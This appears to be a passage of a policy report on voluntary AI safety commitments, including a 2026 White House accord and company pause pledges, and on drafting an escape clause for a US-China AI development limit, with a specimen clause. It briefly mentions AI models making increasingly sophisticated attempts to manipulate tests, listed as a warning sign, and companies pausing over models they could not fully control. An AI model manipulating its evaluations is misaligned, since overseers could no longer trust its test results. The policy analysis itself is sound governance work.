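On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to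 have an outside auditor test the controls independently, and a board committee oversee all of this work and see that problems are fixed.

The signatories set no capability threshold or deadline, and they did not say what counts as a problem or what a company must do if it cannot fix one. Because these terms are so loose, the accord hardly needs an escape or withdrawal clause, and it has neither. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or agreed testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

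An auditor can still find something that a company would prefer to keep quiet, and a board committee will find it harder to ignore a written finding. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to its employees', which goes further than the accord. The signatories also acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". If Congress did, auditors could one day establish whether a trigger had fired.

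### The cases by outcome

| Case | Written trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul promise to publish a framework, 2025 | A date | Honoured by about 12 of 20, some late; breached by the rest |
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025 | A capability that it could not rule out | Honoured, after it had narrowed the standard |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | A capability without matching safeguards | Rewritten before it fired |
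| OpenAI's August pause | The Critical level, for part of it | Honoured, on OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI's September pause | None | Voluntary restraint |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Probably, insufficient safeguards | Probably honoured |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | None | Voluntary restraint |
| EU high-risk duties | A date | Rewritten before it fired |
| Council of Europe convention | A state's own finding | Untested |
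| White House accord | None | Untested |

The two cases of voluntary restraint fit none of the six outcomes, because nobody had promised anything. They are also the two longest halts in the table, if OpenAI's September pause lasted into November. The companies had written triggers based on what their models could do, but they stopped in 2026 mostly because of evidence that they could not fully control or secure their existing models, a problem their policies covered much less.

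No company in these cases publicly used its competitor exception. To use its own, OpenAI would have to show that a rival was dangerous and admit to weakening its protections, while rewriting its policy takes only a decision by its leaders. Importing countries made a similar choice when they turned from trade safeguards to antidumping duties, which had looser requirements.

Ten cases, three of them concerning Anthropic and three OpenAI, are too few and too concentrated to give a reliable compliance rate. Nearly everything known about them comes from the companies, and a company that ignored its own threshold would have little reason to announce it. Google DeepMind may be absent from the list of pauses because it had no comparable incidents or because it disclosed less. All the pauses also happened within four months, while regulators and the press were watching closely. The cases do show that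 a leading developer can stop for a few weeks even if its rivals don't, but they leave open what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead for good.

Amodei concludes that only a law can secure wide compliance. Anthropic will test, on its own, a 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model to improve later ones, and he wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days, apparently at the same step. Legislators can rewrite a rule too, as the EU did, but that took about eight months and the votes of two institutions, while Anthropic's board can change the company's rule in a day.

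## Writing an escape clause for an international AI agreement

The federal law that Amodei wants would not bind a developer in China. If the United States and China agree to limit AI development, each will ask what it may do if the other cheats or if an emergency makes the limit dangerous to keep. Neither government has accepted such a limit, but researchers have published draft terms, and the earlier cases offer some guidance on writing an escape clause.

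### How an AI agreement would differ

A state that uses an escape clause to train a more capable AI model keeps the model after the escape ends, whereas a steel tariff stops helping steelmakers soon after a government removes it. The state's engineers also know how to train another model, possibly with the first one's help. *AI breakout time*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that each new model speeds up the development of its successor. A state that broke a limit set close to a dangerous capability would therefore need little time to reach that capability.

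An international AI agreement depends on very few states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI much smarter than humans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments can thus achieve most of an agreement's purpose by themselves, but the other members, even together, would not be strong enough to punish either of them.

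A training run is harder for other countries to observe than a tariff, because it takes place inside a guarded building while a tariff is published in an official gazette. The post *Is a pause enforceable?*, which presents a 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten, concludes that a pause looks enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or their equivalent. Concealment may raise that number, and according to the paper, nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities even ten times as large. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, is more confident. He told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to pass off as other work. Both views may be right for now, but runs will become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

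Events could also move faster than a notice period allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continues development from the first day, it catches up in 12 months. It needs more than six because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year catches up in only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years in 5.7. In the nineteenth month, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

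Gan invented the payoffs, so the exact month means little. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, although in the same example a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced stage first. Even so, if chips keep accumulating, a pause becomes easier to break the longer it lasts.

### What a lasting gain does to the fee

The invented trade example can illustrate the difficulty. An ordinary escape gains a government 5, and the future of the agreement is worth 30 to it, so any fee between 5 and 30 works. If escaping also leaves the government with something worth 20 afterwards, the gain from an ordinary escape rises to 25, and the fee has to lie between 25 and 30.

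| Lasting gain | Gain from escaping in ordinary times | Workable fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 to 30 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 to 30 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 to 30 |
| 25 | 30 | None, the range has closed |
| 30 | 35 | None, and breaking the agreement pays |

Once the lasting gain passes 25, a government gains more by cheating in an ordinary period than the agreement's entire future is worth to it, so it will break the agreement whatever the fee.

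The true range is probably narrower than the table shows. A state with the better model has less to fear from a race, so the ceiling of 30 falls too. Patience also helps less than it did in the trade case, because a patient government values both the agreement and the better model highly. If the model gives the government an advantage worth 10 in every later period, as much as the agreement itself, no fee would work, however patient the government is.

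Negotiators cannot measure these values, so even a range of 25 to 30 is little practical help. Governments will escape routinely if the fee is slightly too low, and the first crisis will end the agreement if it is slightly too high. Negotiators would do better to reduce the gain than to look for the perfect fee.

### Taking the gain back

One method is joint custody of a trained model. The parties could keep its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, on hardware that runs only with keys from both sides. Because anyone can copy a file in minutes, custody would have to start before training. It also would not affect what the engineers know. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data, and that a durable halt would address all three.

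The parties could instead ban all use of the model once the emergency is over. Governments can quickly enforce such a ban on public use. In June 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday, after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* adds that the company could comply only by disabling its most capable models for everyone. But a company may still use a model internally after customers lose access, perhaps to design its successor. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, inspectors would have to monitor their use as well as their training. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, or check that chips run only approved models.

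Sharing the results would leave nobody ahead. Sharing makes most sense for knowledge that protects everyone, such as how to detect a model's misbehaviour. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 25 instead of month 18 if both countries commit to verified safety research at the leader's level. Sharing a dangerous model also cancels the advantage, but it gives the danger to a second government.

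Finally, a state could make up for the computing time by leaving as many chips idle after the emergency as it used during it. Inspectors can count chips and hours far more easily than they can estimate the value of knowledge. But the state would give up less by waiting. If its computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the same number of idle chips would be only a quarter as large a share of its total after a year. The state would also still have the model after leaving the chips idle.

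Custody and a ban on use deal with the model, and repayment deals with the time, but nothing fully recovers what the engineers learned. If the methods together took back 15 of the 20 in the illustration, the range of workable fees would widen again to between 10 and 30. The surest way to limit the rest is to restrict what a state may train.

### The drafting choices

The EU's experience is a reason to keep the list of permitted grounds short and closed. Ministers stretched "exceptional circumstances" from earthquakes to a war in its fourth year and then to heat pumps. An AI agreement could permit just two grounds: an emergency that is already causing mass harm and that existing models cannot contain, and a proven breach by another party. The main objection is that the list may omit the worst emergency. A state facing it would probably break the agreement, as Ukraine did with landmines. Drafters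 have to accept that risk if they want to exclude pretexts.

Someone other than the state invoking the escape clause should certify that its grounds for doing so are met. The American steel tariffs stayed in place while judges examined them, and in 2020 no institution settled whether the American letter on Iran was valid. The certifying panel should therefore be set up in advance and be required to rule within days. It would also need its own evidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs. They could check most claims about a known laboratory, though not about a hidden one. Great powers dislike letting outsiders rule on their security, as the United States showed over Article XXI. They might more readily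 accept a panel that decides only questions of fact, such as whether a training run of a given size took place.

If the panel reaches no decision, the limit should stay in force. The Iran resolution showed that a reversed default can defeat a veto, but also that states can refuse to apply the result. In AI the default could be built into the hardware. Scher and colleagues describe locks that stop a chip from working unless several parties regularly approve its use. A serious objection is that a rival could then switch off chips that hospitals, banks and armies depend on, and a hacker might do the same. Locks that blocked only training would be much safer, if engineers can make them reliable.

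A drafter could cap the amount a state can take, as the yearly limits on critical uses of methyl bromide and the EU's ceiling of 1.5% of GDP do. The cap might allow an emergency run of up to a tenth of the computing power used for the largest run before the agreement. It would have to shrink each year, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run at a fixed cap would match the ability of the largest earlier run after a little more than two years. A cap small enough to prevent a large, lasting gain may also be too small to solve the emergency.

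An end date is easy to postpone, as the Commission showed with the general escape clause in 2022. Each permission should lapse after a short period unless the panel renews it. The end date has to apply to the model as well as the permission, or the state keeps everything it gained. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expect a whole agreement to expire would spend its last months preparing to expand. The same could happen on a smaller scale with a permission.

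Countries with methyl bromide exemptions had to account for what they acquired, used and stored, and a state that invokes an escape clause from an AI limit could report its computing in the same way. The main objection is that these reports could reveal too much. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. The reports should therefore cover only chips and hours, which reveal much less than code or data.

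The steel case also showed that a state can use an escape clause without giving anything up. A state that escapes an AI agreement should have to give something up even when the escape was justified, because the model is just as useful either way. This will seem harsh if the state has just suffered an attack. Requiring it to leave some of its chips idle, but only after the emergency, is easier to defend than a fine. Unlike a fine, it also takes something that the most advanced state cannot easily buy back.

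How much notice a state should give before withdrawing depends on whom the notice protects. Finke recommends four months, reasoning that a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre in about that time and that members should be free to respond before it overtakes them. Roughly seven in ten agreements in a sample of 86 have longer notice periods. Scher and colleagues recommend twelve months. Canada's exit from Kyoto supports the longer period, since a state that can leave quickly can wait to see whether its obligation will hurt. An escape clause can address Finke's legitimate concern better than a short notice period can. If members may match a non-member's training run under a capped permission, they don't need to be able to leave in four months. For this to work, the second ground in the specimen below would have to be extended to non-members.

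The competitor exception is the hardest term to get right. Anthropic's policy drops the duty to delay if a close rival is careless, or if the company cannot tell whether it is. A treaty should require proof and allow only a matching response, though this limit makes cheating harder to deter, as Gan's model can illustrate. Each country in the model values a pause by both at 2.5, a secret advance that the other never answers at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If discovery leads to an open race, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. Suppose instead that the other country may only match what the cheat did, and that this leaves the cheat with 2.0. The chance of being caught then has to reach 58%.

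A matching rule therefore needs much better inspection. It may still be worth having, because in Gan's example the probability of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause. But a skilled cheat may leave no evidence that a panel would accept, and the honest party's only lawful response would then be to withdraw.

### A specimen clause

These choices could be combined in about 150 words.

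1. A Party may exceed the training limit only (a) to counter an attack or epidemic that is causing mass harm and that existing models cannot contain, or (b) to match another Party's breach.
2. The Panel shall rule within ten days, on evidence that all Parties can examine. Members from the Parties concerned shall not vote. Unless the Panel approves, the limit stands.
3. Under (a), the Party may use a tenth of the computing of the largest run before this Agreement, reduced yearly for gains in efficiency. Under (b), it may use as much as the Panel finds the other Party used.
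4. Approval lapses after 90 days unless the Panel renews it. The Party shall report its computing weekly.
5. The Parties shall hold any resulting model under joint keys and seal it when approval lapses. After using (a), the Party shall leave idle twice the computing it used.
6. Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after notice, once the Party has met these duties.

The doubling in paragraph 5 compensates for about six months' delay in repayment, on Gan's assumption about the growth of computing power.

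### Three situations

Suppose AI-written malware is shutting down hospitals in several countries, and the defenders' current models cannot keep up. The government can keep using those models without limit, because the clause restricts only training. It applies to do more training, and the panel approves on the eighth day. If the largest earlier run was the size of GPT-6 Astra's, a tenth of it is between 13,000 and 20,000 chips for 90 days. That is probably enough to adapt an existing model to the malware but not to train a new generation of models.

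Eight days is a long time for a closed hospital, but the wait does less harm than it seems to because training would take weeks anyway and engineers could prepare the data in the meantime. A bigger weakness is that the malware could return after the parties have sealed the model. The government would then have to apply again, and the panel would need a quick way to reopen the file without a new training run.

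In the second situation, a government wants to train a larger model and falsely accuses its rival of a secret run, citing intelligence it refuses to show. The panel cannot rely on evidence that the accused party has not seen, so the limit stands. If forged evidence did convince the panel, the accuser would be allowed a run as large as the one it had invented, although the finished model would be under joint keys. The panel would have to establish the size of the alleged run separately, because a lying accuser would have reason to exaggerate it.

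Some honest accusers would also lose their cases under the rule on open evidence. In the INF dispute, the United States could point to the Dutch government's own intelligence on the Russian missile, but a state will seldom reveal a source to the country it is spying on. Drafters could let the panel hear secret evidence if two governments that do not normally share intelligence both confirm it. This would help prove real cheating, but two governments with a common interest might agree on a false story.

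In the last situation, the panel establishes that a party has trained a banned model, but an ally of the injured state refuses to condemn the breach. The injured state can still respond without delay, because permission does not depend on a vote among the members. It may only match the breach, however. The clause does not support an argument that the ally's refusal means the agreement has failed and frees the state from all limits, since neither ground mentions condemnation.

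The ally's trade with the violator could matter more than its silence. Fithian points out that one Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes their optics. If the ally keeps selling the violator such equipment, the violator can expand while the injured state is limited to matching past use. The specimen doesn't address this, so a separate article would have to require suppliers to stop deliveries after a finding. Even an automatic duty depends on the government that has to carry it out, as Russia and China showed with Iran.

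### What existing proposals offer

| Proposal | Duration | How one state gets out | What a departing state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | No advanced AI chips |
| Finke's recommendation | A fixed period, then conditions set by a new organisation | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances | Its chips and models |
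| The "hardwired pause" | About ten years | It would have to rebuild a supply of training chips | Chips that can only run approved models |
| The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as Gan models it | Five years, 2035 to 2040 | It restarts if inspectors catch the other side advancing | Its models and a growing stock of chips |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with the lasting gain more directly than the others. During the notice period, a departing state must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A state leaving in order to race will not do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, and rely on deterrence. They also list stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, and key data centres placed in third countries that could seize them.

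Article XII is the draft's main answer to cheating. A party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may act on its own finding through sabotage, seizure or, as a last resort, a military strike. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and an executive council reviews the action afterwards. The United States and China are the council's first members, and a surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country can block an inspection on its own territory. A government acting on a false accusation could then go from a refused inspection to a strike, and the review would come too late to prevent it. Letting the accuser match the alleged breach instead would also be dangerous, but it would not destroy the rival's buildings if the accusation proved wrong.

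More than two dozen researchers published the hardwired pause proposal in early October 2026. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones, and governments would phase out the old chips. In an article carried by Mint, three of the researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, wrote that they expect the pause to hold because the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which the later losses from a collapse may outweigh the immediate gain from reneging. The trade example rests on the same reasoning, which is weaker when the gain from reneging lasts.

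The chips would fix much of that weakness, since a state that left the agreement would have little to train on. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to recover if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain. The hardwired pause would keep the factories running, so recovery would presumably be quicker. The authors' articles describe no withdrawal or escape clause, but they do suggest an exemption for "internationally governed scientific preserves" where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. The experience with methyl bromide suggests giving the preserves a cap and a yearly review from the start, before anyone depends on them.

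In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two countries to agree on early warning signs. These include AI doing much more AI research on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards, specified development steps would slow or stop before it arrived. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for companies, is triggered by a failed safety test. The developer would pause, other developers would pause related work after hearing of the failure, and all would resume once they had adequate precautions.

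If an obligation applies only once a warning sign appears, states have less to escape from before then. But the dispute shifts to whether the sign has appeared. Companies would supply many of the measurements, and Anthropic revised its own threshold for automated research twice within five months. Wagman recognises that independent evaluators inside companies cannot by themselves reassure a rival state. She thinks the aim should be to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance is the rational choice. A certifying panel like the one in the specimen would fit this scheme well, since somebody has to interpret the indicators.

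### The case for having no escape clause

Some people think nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI, so a ban on them should have no exceptions. A more practical objection to an escape clause is that it could encourage preparations to cheat. If a single justified escape can put one state permanently ahead, each side has to keep chips and engineers ready in case the other escapes, which shortens the time either would need to cheat. Governments have also stretched most of the grounds for escape examined so far. The Ottawa Convention has no escape clause, and Finke points out that even the UN Charter has no termination clause.

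The usual argument for an escape clause is that states need some flexibility before they will sign, and that a state in real danger will act anyway. Scher and colleagues concede the last point, writing that no agreement can stop a party from protecting itself as it thinks necessary. Without a clause, that party would breach the agreement openly or secretly, with no cap and no duty to report or to give up the model.

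General treaty law would not fill the gap either. Finke sees a likely case for the rule on fundamental changes of circumstances if a country outside the agreement comes close to overtaking the members. But the rule excludes changes the parties foresaw, an exclusion that weakened Ukraine's case on landmines, and anyone negotiating an AI pause would foresee an outsider catching up.

Negotiators could include either of the two grounds in the specimen without the other. The case against an escape clause is fairly strong for emergencies, because training a frontier model takes months and states could always use the models they already had. Few emergencies would therefore require a new model, and negotiators who could not agree on an emergency ground would lose little by leaving it out.

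The right to respond to a breach is much harder to give up. In Gan's model, a country is deterred from advancing secretly by the prospect that the other will find out and restart its own programme. If the other country would keep waiting whatever it found, cheating would raise the cheat's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, however good the inspectors were. An agreement that forbade any response would therefore give each side reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat.
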